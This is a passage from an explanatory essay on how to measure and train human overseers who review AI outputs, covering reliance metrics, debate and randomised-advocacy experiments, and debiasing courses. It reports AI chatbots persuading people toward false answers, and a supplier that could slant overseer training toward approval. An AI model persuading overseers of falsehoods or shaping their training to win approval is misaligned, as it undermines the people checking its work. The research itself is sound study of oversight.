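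The formula for d' also assumes bell curves of equal width. When people give ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, Seabrooke and colleagues avoid this assumption by plotting H against F at every point of the rating scale and computing the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect discrimination. A second problem is that z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, handles this by adding 0.5 to the rate's numerator and 1 to its denominator. A reviewer who rejects none of 80 sound outputs then gets an F of 0.5/81, or 0.6%.

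Small trials are a bigger problem in practice. With 20 flawed and 80 sound outputs, the standard error of d' is about a third of a point, so the gap between 1.03 and 1.53 in the worked example could easily be due to chance. A real comparison would need many hundreds of outputs.

### Splitting the results by whether the assistant was right

d' can rise substantially even if Lena's own judgment hasn't improved. If Assistant B is usually right and she copies it, her verdicts will carry more information about the outputs, but all of the added information will come from the assistant. One way to check for this is to score her verdicts separately for cases where the assistant was right and cases where it was wrong. Shi and colleagues scored verdicts this way and found that, on questions their assistant got wrong, the panel's verdicts were worse with its help.

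*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) covers ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. Its estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when the AI was wrong. The average effect was positive because the AI was right 77% of the time. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had treated its advice the same way, there would have been almost no average gain.

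A finer version uses only cases where the person and the AI disagree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice and act accordingly. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures this with two ratios. The person answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again.

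relative AI reliance = (cases where she was wrong, the AI was right and she switched) ÷ (all cases where she was wrong and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where she was right, the AI was wrong and she held firm) ÷ (all cases where she was right and the AI was wrong)

Someone who always copies the AI scores 1 on the first ratio and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Without the person's answer from before they saw the advice, nobody can tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with correct advice recognised that it was correct or already thought so.

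Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on half of them. When people saw only the AI's advice, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When the words that had influenced the AI were also highlighted, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant and the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant, so the highlighting seems to have helped people choose when to switch rather than merely making them more compliant.

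Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study barely distinguished right advice from wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 30% of cases where it was right and 28% where it was wrong. The 71.9% therefore looks more like stubbornness than the ability to recognise wrong advice, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpreted it. People did somewhat better in Berger and colleagues' data, switching in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% where it was wrong.

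Writing down one's own view before seeing the AI's is itself a debiasing technique, so an experiment that measures reliance by collecting a first answer may make people look more independent than they would be at work.

### Randomising which side the assistant supports

If the assistant always argues for what it believes, and it is usually right, nobody can tell whether people follow it because its arguments are good or because it is persuasive. Researchers can separate these explanations by tossing a coin to decide which answer it defends. The share of people who end up agreeing with it shows how strongly it influences them. How much higher that share is when it defends the true answer than when it defends a false one shows how much the truth contributes.

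Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a test of this kind with 123 students, who answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the last conversation, the chatbot always argued against the student's answer, and chance determined whether that answer was right. The chatbot persuaded the student 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students' accuracy fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it.

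The students felt least sure of themselves on these questions. Where they felt confident, true claims were more persuasive than false ones. In the opening conversations of this experiment and a second one, before the chatbot had built up a track record, it persuaded 84% of students when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Knowing something about the subject seems to be what lets people resist a false argument, so overseers whose systems know more than they do may not be able to resist one.

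Other experiments use the same design to test methods of oversight. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one 22.9% of the time after hearing a single adviser argue a randomly assigned side, and 8.6% of the time after hearing two advisers debate.

However, a coin toss removes a risk that overseers face in ordinary use. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that an overseer normally has good reason to believe the system is right most of the time. She may therefore defer to its sincere answer, which she doesn't learn in an experiment where its side is assigned at random. A model trained to be truthful may also argue badly for answers it would not give. Randomising is therefore a good way to test whether an argument format favours the truth,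 but not to estimate how often overseers will be misled in ordinary use.

The method also works on numbers. An assistant might suggest 50% to some reviewers of Lena's pump report and 20% to others. If both groups moved to the figure they were given, the correction would not have come from their reading of the evidence.

### Testing with the assistant switched off

None of this shows whether the overseer has learned anything. Testing that requires her to judge new cases alone, preferably weeks later. Lena might work with the assistant through March, then review reports on faulty valves without it in May. A comparison group that never had the assistant should review the same reports, since she might have improved with practice anyway. As the Indian headlines showed, the experimenters should also swap the early and late cases between groups, in case one set is easier.

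Few studies test whether people's judgment has improved or only their verdict has shifted. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial test, in which some participants judged a different claim on the same topic after a debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as transfer, but the rise was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0), and the test came immediately after the debate.

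Results can also reverse over time. Jain and colleagues found that as fact-checkers gained practice, even the initially most helpful form of assistance stopped helping them, and forms that pushed them toward a verdict became harmful.

An assistant that only nudges Lena can still be worth having if she does no better on a test without it, as long as it is always available. But its makers can then claim only that her verdicts are better, and they have to show that she and the assistant together do better than the AI would without her.

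### Scoring probabilities

Many overseers give a probability instead of a plain yes or no. The usual measure of these is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was not, so lower scores are better. Suppose Lena says 80% on a series of reports like the one about the pump seals, and half of them turn out to be right. She scores 0.04 on those and 0.64 on the rest, an average of 0.34. Saying 50% each time would have given her 0.25, the lowest average that any single figure could give. The score therefore rewards people for stating the probability that the evidence supports.

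An improved score still doesn't prove better judgment. If Lena drops to 50% because the assistant told her to, her average falls from 0.34 to 0.25, whether or not she understood why. In the worked example, where 20 outputs in 100 are flawed, a reviewer who gives every output a 20% chance of being flawed scores 0.16 without reading any of them. Statisticians therefore split the score into two parts. Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. If she is perfectly calibrated, things she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Resolution is how well her probabilities separate flawed outputs from sound ones. The reviewer who always says 20% has perfect calibration but no resolution.

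Confidence alone is a poor measure of better judgment. In the last conversations of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students' average confidence in their answers rose from 21% to 76%, but their accuracy did not rise.

### Would it be better just to defer to the AI?

An overseer can do better with an assistant than without one and still do worse than no overseer. In the worked example, deferring to the system under review means approving everything, which gives a baseline of 80 right verdicts. Lena also gets 80 right without help, fewer with Assistant A and more with Assistant B. If missed flaws do serious harm, the number of right verdicts is a poor measure, and approving everything looks much worse. Where a separate assistant gives its own verdicts, those verdicts are the baseline.

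The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

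People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews and reached 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, though their data cannot prove it. If they are right, overseers will find it harder to add anything as AI improves.

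In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis* and found much the same pattern with generative AI. They used AI agents to find and code 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons bear on the second result, and the researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied enormously between experiments in both analyses. The method is slightly biased too, because picking whichever side scored higher after the fact favours the side that got lucky.

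Recchia and colleagues argue that any method of oversight should have to do better than simply deferring to the model. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They think some of the gains may have come from people answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy adds people's own knowledge to the model's, but it involves no skill at catching the model's mistakes, and it will help less as models come to know more.

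People can do better than simply deferring to the AI. Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI alone, by giving people only the cases the AI was unsure about and showing them evidence without a verdict. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a ceiling to the baseline: the score a person would get by combining her own first prediction with the AI's in the best possible way. If that ceiling is barely above the AI's own score, better use of the advice will hardly help, and the overseer needs information the AI doesn't have.

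### When nobody knows the answer

Nearly all of these measures require knowing the right answers. Researchers can plant flaws, wait for events or ask better-qualified people, but each method covers only some of the mistakes that matter. They can't plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of, and a reviewer's d' on planted flaws may be a poor guide to how well she would detect that kind. For some questions, the right answers also depend on which standard researchers choose. Langer and colleagues note that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness first. The same reviewer might therefore seem good at detecting unfairness under one standard but merely strict under another.

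Without an answer key, a change in the threshold looks the same as a change in the work, as it did with the code reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study.

Randomising which side the assistant argues still partly tests Lena's judgment. If her verdict depends on the side it happened to argue, her employer can learn little about the pumps from that verdict, whether or not it is correct. But a verdict that stays the same may come from sound judgment or from obstinacy, and the test doesn't show which.

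Overseers face the same difficulty when they decide whether to trust an assistant. Jones and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 420 students, some of whom learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, the chatbot argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of. Among students who got feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 21% if it had been wrong in all four. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that four wrong answers made the chatbot less persuasive.

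## Training overseers before they judge

Training ends before the overseer sees a case, so any later test measures her unassisted judgment. That makes training easier to evaluate than most kinds of debiasing, and for decades the results were discouraging. *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) cites a string of findings since the 1980s that trained experts such as doctors, estate agents and philosophers did no better on unfamiliar problems. It also quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a founder of the field, as saying in 2018 that long training might at best teach people to reason when something cues them to, and that "the world doesn't provide cues".

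Newer courses have done better, though mostly on tests that their designers wrote.

### What a debiasing course contains

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff listed four ways a course could try to reduce bias: warn people about a bias, tell them which way it skews their judgment, give them feedback, and coach them at length. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two computer games that do all four. In the first, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a vanished neighbour and clears her of a crime over three levels that share the same structure.

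1. The player tests hunches and judges other characters on thin evidence, which tends to bring out the biases the game is about.
2. Experts explain each bias, with real examples such as the American analysts who concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and suggest ways of avoiding it.
3. The player estimates how biased she has just been, then sees her actual score.
4. She practises on new problems and finds out straight away how she did.

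In one practice problem, someone bakes a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, and it turns out well. A better test of whether the honey was the reason is to put the sugar back and keep the margarine and brown flour, though it is tempting to bake another cake with honey. For Lena, the engineer with the pump report, the equivalent is to ask how often similar pumps with older seals fail, a figure that was on the page she skimmed.

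The explanation in the second step seems necessary. *Adieu Bias*, a study of training for French speakers, cites evidence that telling people only whether they were right or wrong barely improves their accuracy on a well-known trick question. Many people already half-sense that their answer is wrong but don't know how to find the right one.

Explaining biases isn't enough by itself either. Morewedge and colleagues compared each game with a half-hour training video that covered the same biases and suggested strategies but gave no feedback or practice. In the first experiment, viewers scored higher than players at recognising and naming the biases (69 out of 100, against 59), but the players' own answers were less biased.

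### How long the effect lasts

The researchers randomly assigned the participants, 243 in one experiment and 238 in the other, to a game or a video. Everyone took a test of bias before the training and another straight afterwards, and about four-fifths took a third online eight or twelve weeks later. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the tendency to explain what people do by their character rather than their circumstances. The second covered anchoring, the assumption that other people think as we do, and the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks.

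| Training | Fall in bias score immediately | Fall in bias score at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Second video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

Roughly three-quarters of the games' effect remained two or three months later. The first game's effect on confirmation bias faded more, from an initial reduction of 1.09 standard deviations to 0.58 after eight weeks.

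These figures probably overstate the effect of the training, because neither experiment had an untrained group and people may improve on a test simply by taking it again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later study of five such games in which some participants watched an unrelated video instead. They also became less biased over eight weeks, but the players improved more. The games took about an hour, twice as long as the videos, so the comparison doesn't show that playing is better than watching for the same length of time. Anchoring matters for overseers because they often see an AI system's figure before they form their own, but the study's anchoring questions were so inconsistent with one another that Korteling and colleagues dismiss those results as meaningless.

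Korteling and colleagues searched for every study that had checked whether debiasing lasts. They found 52 articles, but 29 were not proper studies of debiasing. Only 12 measured bias at least two weeks after the training. Eleven of those 12 tested games or videos, largely on the same few biases, and none followed people for longer than twelve weeks. The reviewers wanted follow-ups of at least a year.

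Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed students who took a semester-long critical thinking course at an American university. The course taught five rules, each with a rhyme to help students remember it. The rhyme for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, is "If something impresses, it probably regresses" (Daily Nous, *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students*, 2026). The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, so that students would commit to it, and then spent the rest of the semester mixing in harder cases where they were likely to forget it.

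Sixteen months after the course, the trained students still outperformed students from other philosophy classes by more than 0.8 standard deviations on four of the five rules. The fifth was the gambler's fallacy, which hardly anyone had committed to begin with. On a question about sunk costs, which can't be recovered and so shouldn't affect a decision, the trained students rated a bad argument's strength 1.9 out of 7, while the others rated it 4.2. However, only 28 of the 113 trained students answered the last survey, and those who remembered the course fondly may have been more likely to reply. Each test also had only one question per rule. This is the most encouraging result on retention so far, but it came from a whole semester of practice, which few employers would pay for.

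### Whether it carries over to other work

Training in a game about a missing neighbour is useful to Lena only if it transfers to her own task. Morewedge and colleagues tested a modest kind of transfer. Their questions covered six forms of confirmation bias, and the first game taught only three of them. Eight weeks later, players had also improved on the untaught forms, by 0.65 standard deviations. But the questions came from the same researchers and were plainly the same sort of test.

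Korteling and colleagues set a harder standard, which only one study met. People had to behave differently in a realistic setting, on a different kind of problem, without knowing that anyone was testing them for bias.

That study, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), involved graduate students at the business school HEC Paris. The school invited them to play *Missing*, a game that it said could improve their managerial decisions. In an ordinary class with a different teacher, each student also had to solve a business case that wasn't on the syllabus. Some had already played the game by then and others had not, and nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

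The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The student leads a motor-racing team whose engines sometimes fail, and must decide whether to race on a cold day. The possible winnings make racing attractive. One chart shows the temperatures at which engines failed, but shows no pattern by itself. A second shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only someone who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. A student who wants to race and finds nothing alarming in the first chart has little reason to look hard at the second.

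Among the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. That is a drop of about 13 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 19%. The accepted manuscript of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* and the researchers' 2024 article both give the relative reduction as 29%, which doesn't fit these percentages. The abstract now on the publisher's site has the correct 19%. Korteling and colleagues at one point misread this figure as meaning that training transferred for about 19% of the students.

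The students had chosen when to play, so the comparison was not randomised. Keener students might have signed up for earlier sessions, and the trained group did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and test scores. It was also larger, if anything, among the 50 students who happened to play within a day before or after the case. In that group, half of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not.

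The evidence that the transfer lasted is weaker. Of the students who had played within the previous eleven days, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had played about six or seven weeks before. The two figures don't differ significantly, and Sellier and colleagues conclude that the effect had not faded. But the second group had only 57 students, and its 63% is not reliably different from the untrained group's 72% either.

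A more recent test, closer to what overseers do, found no transfer. *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students* reports an experiment in which 149 students took either a short computer course on rational thinking, with eight practice tasks and detailed feedback, or a course on how to read. After a week, the first group had improved more at rational thinking, but it was no better than the second at judging how well an argument's reasons supported its conclusion (the estimated effect was 0.00). Both groups had improved at that, probably from practice with the test. Preliminary results from a second experiment were the same. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train Lena, because most of what she does with a report is judge whether the reasons support the conclusion.

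The failure was also surprising, because students who were good at one skill before the course tended to be good at the other. *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021) distinguishes three ways transfer can fail: people may not recognise that a new problem calls for what they learned, may not recall it, or may not manage to apply it. Bishop and colleagues built their course around the first, on the theory that students already accept the rules but don't notice when one is relevant. If that theory is right, an overseer needs practice on many dissimilar cases, and perhaps a reminder when a real case comes up.

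The effect of training may also depend on who is trained. Baruh and Cemalcılar (2026) found that teachers, but not students, were less biased on unrelated tasks after watching short videos about biases in university life.

### Better judgment or just more caution

In the racing case, the right answer was always to withdraw, so a student whom the game had only made more timid would also have counted as a success. The misinformation game *Bad News* had the same problem, since its players may have learned to distrust every headline.

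Sellier and colleagues saw this difficulty and checked whether training still had an effect after accounting for the trained students' lower confidence in their decisions. It did, though only just (p = 0.047). They also counted the arguments in the students' written explanations. Trained students gave fewer reasons for racing (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07) and hardly any more reasons against it (1.23 versus 1.08). This could mean that they had stopped collecting support for what they wanted to do, or that they decided to play safe and then explained why. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have distinguished these explanations much better than either analysis.

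Bishop and colleagues had their students rate two reasonable arguments alongside the five bad ones. By the end of the semester, the trained students' rating of the bad sunk-cost argument had fallen from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other students' rating stayed at about 5.5. The trained students' ratings of the two reasonable arguments fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 and from 6.1 to 5.9, and neither change differed significantly from the other students'. In signal detection terms, the trained students had become more sensitive and had barely moved their threshold. Bishop and colleagues note that these students were a little harsher on the reasonable arguments, but can't say whether that was excessive scepticism or healthy humility.

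Two sound arguments is a small sample, and the students had chosen to take the course. One of the researchers taught it and the tests all had the same format, so some students may have learned to recognise the kind of question their teacher liked to ask. Still, any course for overseers could easily copy the method by testing them on sound outputs as well as flawed ones.

### Training people who already judge for a living

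Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Experienced reviewers might have less to learn, or might resent being told that they are biased. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested the experts behind one European country's official assessment of risks such as floods and terrorism. They ran the test in 2022, at the conference that concluded the assessment. Seventy-one analysts took part, and the 56 who gave usable answers were more than half of all such analysts in the country. The researchers compared them with 116 master's students in related subjects.

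The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a scripted lecture on biases and then worked through the racing case together, this time as a lesson.

Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups. The partial eta squared was 0.109, conventionally between a medium and a large effect, so the change from before to after accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores that the other factors in the analysis did not explain. The analysts had started out less biased than the students, even on questions unrelated to their work, which the researchers had not expected. The bias blind spot shrank only slightly, with an effect size of 0.034, and people whose blind spot shrank were no more likely than others to show a drop in confirmation bias.

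So expertise did not stop the training from working. But the second test came straight after the lesson, and there was no later one. There was also no untrained group, so people may have done better because they were answering such questions for the second time. Even after the training, the analysts gave the biased answer to at least a third of the confirmation-bias questions.

### How large the average effect is

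When researchers randomly assign people to a control group, the effects look smaller. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Across the 41 trials that allowed a comparison, training reduced how often people committed biases (g = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

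A difference of 0.26 standard deviations means that the average trained student is less biased than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. If susceptibility follows a bell curve, a question that misleads 50 of every 100 untrained students would mislead about 40 of every 100 trained ones, or between 35 and 44 across the confidence interval. Nobody would notice this difference on a single decision, but an organisation that makes thousands of decisions might well find the training worthwhile, especially since showing a video again costs almost nothing.

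Even the average of 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means weaknesses in design or reporting that could distort a result. They also found some sign that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Most trials tested people on the tasks the training targeted, so the average is weak evidence about judgment outside the classroom.

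*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, written by members of the review team, describes the results behind the average. Games worked better than lectures, and overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. Courses on several biases worked better than courses on one, a finding that the University of Queensland (2025) also stressed when it announced the results. But confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge".

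That last finding is hard to reconcile with the studies of the game, the racing case and the risk analysts, in which confirmation bias fell. Part of the explanation may be that none of those three studies compared trained people with a randomly assigned untrained group. Their measures were also narrow. Most of the questions were about which card to turn over or which ingredient to change, and Korteling and colleagues suspect that people learn a "trick" for such puzzles without losing the general habit of favouring what they already believe. Someone can know how to test whether honey improved a cake and still skim the page that exonerates the seals. But the game reduced confirmation bias more than the video did in a randomised comparison, so practice and feedback, or perhaps just the extra half-hour, had some effect.

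I would expect a short course to help Lena a little with confirmation bias, and would not rely on it.

### Forecasts scored against events

The best evidence that brief training can improve judgments about the real world comes from forecasting. In tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. The organisers randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took less than an hour. It taught them, among other things, to start with how often similar events have happened, update as news comes in, and review their mistakes.

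Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that the training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters, over four years of tournaments. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, while saying 50% every time earns 0.25. The effect is small, but several of the objections to the other studies don't apply here. The study had a randomised control group. Its questions were varied and events decided the answers, so no teacher could have taught to the test. Becoming more suspicious of everything would not have helped, because the Brier score penalises probabilities that are too low as well as those that are too high.

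However, the forecasters worked under better conditions than most overseers can expect. They had volunteered, they knew they were being scored, and they eventually learned whether they had been right. An overseer who approves a subtly flawed report may never find out about the flaw.

When Satopää and colleagues reanalysed the tournaments in 2021, they found that a good part of the gain from training came from reducing random error, so removing bias may not have been its main effect. Reducing random error is just as real an improvement, but averaging several reviewers' estimates also does this. An organisation that already averages estimates might therefore get less from the training than these figures suggest.

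### Where training can still steer

Training steers an overseer less than the other ways of correcting her bias, mainly because it happens before she has a report to judge. When Lena learns to look for evidence against her first hunch, the lesson can't favour a particular verdict. The same habit could lead her to reject a report about faulty seals or to approve it, depending on the evidence. Training also depends on her cooperation, since she can argue with the teacher, decide that a rule is silly, or forget it. Anyone else can inspect the course materials later.

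A course can still lean in one direction through the biases it covers. The agency that funded the *Missing* games picked the six biases because it thought they affected all kinds of intelligence analysis. That was a sensible basis, but a sponsor with a product to sell could choose differently. Suppose the supplier of the AI agent trains the water company's engineers. It could teach them about automation bias, or about algorithm aversion, the tendency to give up on an automated system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Psychologists have documented both. Engineers taught only about automation bias would probably reject more reports, and those taught only about algorithm aversion would probably approve more, though neither course would have told them anything false.

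The choice of examples can bias a course too. In both the Iraq weapons estimate and the Challenger launch, people went ahead when they should have stopped. If every practice case is like these, trainees may learn that stopping is the right answer. A supplier could instead push trainees toward approval with stories about timid reviewers who held up excellent work.

Every syllabus leaves something out, and I think people sometimes need a course that leans in one direction. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, only 14% of testers blocked a clearly dangerous command, so a course that made such people warier would be correcting a measured error. This suggests that course designers should first measure which way the overseers err, then teach them to correct that error and tell them that the course is doing so. Without the measurement, a course for "overly suspicious" reviewers is hard to distinguish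 from one that trains them to approve things.

The effect of a slant is also easier to detect with training than with an assistant present during the decision, because an employer can measure reviewers' sensitivity and threshold before and after the course.

### Courses taught by an AI

The debiasing games were already partly automated. The second gave extra practice questions, up to 16 in all, to players who kept giving biased answers. An AI tutor could also write practice cases that resemble a reviewer's own work. For Lena, it might write fifty short maintenance reports, some sound and some with a planted error, and discuss her verdict on each.

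Evidence that this works is thin. The closest test is *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, which is about planning ahead rather than bias in reviewing. The researchers used AI to find a good strategy for a planning game, then built a tutor to teach it. The tutor commented on how people were thinking a problem through, whereas one comparison group heard only how good their moves were and another got no feedback. In one experiment, 297 people trained and were asked to return a day later for longer problems of five steps each. About 84% came back, in similar proportions from each group, and those the tutor had taught still planned better. This shows that an automated tutor can teach a strategy that carries over to a harder version of the same game a day later, but not that such training would carry over to a task as different as reviewing a pump report,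 or last two months.

Unlike a fixed video, a conversational tutor can supply the reasoning whenever a trainee hesitates. If it does, she may do well in the lessons but worse on her own, as can happen after other dialogues with AI. The tutor would therefore have to withhold its answer until she had committed to her own, and an examiner would have to test her without the tutor's help.

Which AI writes the practice cases also matters. If the agent that writes Lena's reports also wrote her practice cases, they might contain only the kinds of error that it rarely makes or can already recognise. This could happen unintentionally, since a system can hardly plant a mistake it doesn't know about. Lena could then score well on every exercise and still miss the mistakes the agent typically makes. Practice cases based on the agent's past failures, which engineers found later in the field, would prepare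 her better.

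## Prompts and advice at the moment of decision

After a course ends, the overseer decides each case without help. An assistant present while she decides can step in when the bias is affecting her judgment. Suppose the engineer Lena has the pump report open and is about to enter her verdict.

The assistant could give her the unbiased answer, that the evidence supports a probability of about 50%. She only has to read this and decide whether to accept it. When the assistant is gone, she keeps only one better verdict and perhaps a useful fact about pumps.

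It could instead ask her a question, such as how often pumps with older seals fail. She then has to work out the answer herself. If she hears the question often enough, she may learn to ask it unprompted.

Or it could force a pause, for example by hiding the agent's 90% estimate until she has written down her own. She then has to weigh the evidence without any hint of the answer. Afterwards she has a record of what she thought before the advice, and possibly a habit of judging first.

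In experiments so far, giving people answers has had the largest immediate effects, and there is little sign that any of these methods teaches them a lasting skill.

### Four biases, with and without an AI

In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, compared an AI assistant that gives answers with one that asks questions. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 3,793 British and American adults worked through the same scenarios. One group had no AI. A second could choose to chat with "Pip", an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send Pip at least one message before answering. The fourth had to do the same, but BIT had instructed its version of Pip to ask open questions and not to give answers.

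Each scenario had two versions, and the size of the bias was the difference between people's answers to them. In the sunk-cost scenario, people imagined they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then a library offered them a better room for free. Half had paid a non-refundable £300 for the hotel room, and half had paid only a £30 deposit. The other scenario tested outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. People imagined driving a taxi to the airport by a route that makes drivers late 11% of the time, rather than one that makes them late 15% of the time. Half learned that the passenger had missed the flight, and everyone then chose a route for the next trip.

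In the anchoring scenario, people said whether the number of babies born daily in the United States was above or below a random figure, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated the actual number. The last scenario tested the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar one look better. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online bundle for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125, which makes the bundle look like a bargain.

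| Size of the bias | No AI | AI on request | AI shown | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: extra share keeping the hotel after paying £300 | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points* | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: extra share choosing the worse route after a missed flight | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points* | 25 points |
| Anchoring: rise in the median estimate with the higher anchor | 24,000 | about 10,000* | 2,000* | about 20,000 |
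| Decoy: fall in the share choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 18 points* | 30 points* | 17 points |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without AI.

Showing people the AI's advice nearly halved the sunk-cost effect, cut outcome bias by about two-thirds and almost eliminated anchoring. The anchoring result is the least surprising. Without AI, the median estimate after the low anchor was about 600 births a day. In the group that had to consult Pip, it was about 8,200 higher, close to the true figure of 9,900. People had probably just copied Pip's number, which is as useful as looking up any other fact but doesn't make them less susceptible to anchoring.

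The sunk-cost comparison is imperfect because people who had paid only the deposit still owed £270 for the hotel, which gave them an extra reason to switch. But Pip made people in both versions more likely to choose the free and better room, and the unpaid balance explains that result less easily.

Pip made the bias worse with the magazine, so BIT tried the scenario out to see why. Without the decoy, Pip could warn that the $125 price was an anchor, and this warning pushed people towards the cheap subscription. With the decoy, Pip could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards the bundle, and still recommend the bundle. Pip was passing on the bias it had identified, because its advice changed when an option was added that should have made no difference.

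The reflective version did not significantly reduce any of the four biases. Its small apparent gain on sunk costs came from one group choosing worse. Among people who had paid only the deposit, the share choosing the hotel rose from about 23% to 30%, while those who had paid in full chose it about as often with the AI as without it. The reflective AI did narrow the difference between people's answers to two versions of the trolley problem, a dilemma about killing one person to save five. BIT suggests that it got people to notice how similar the two cases are. But philosophers disagree about whether the cases deserve the same answer, so this can't count as removing a bias.

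BIT then took the AI away and gave everyone two new problems, a decoy problem about gym memberships and a sunk-cost problem about going to see a badly reviewed film after buying a ticket. The groups did not differ significantly on either, so neither the help with sunk costs nor the harm with decoys seems to have carried over. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges from boosts by whether the effect lasts once the intervention is removed, and by that test Pip was a nudge. One question per bias could easily miss a small effect, but people who don't apply a lesson minutes later are unlikely to apply it after a month.

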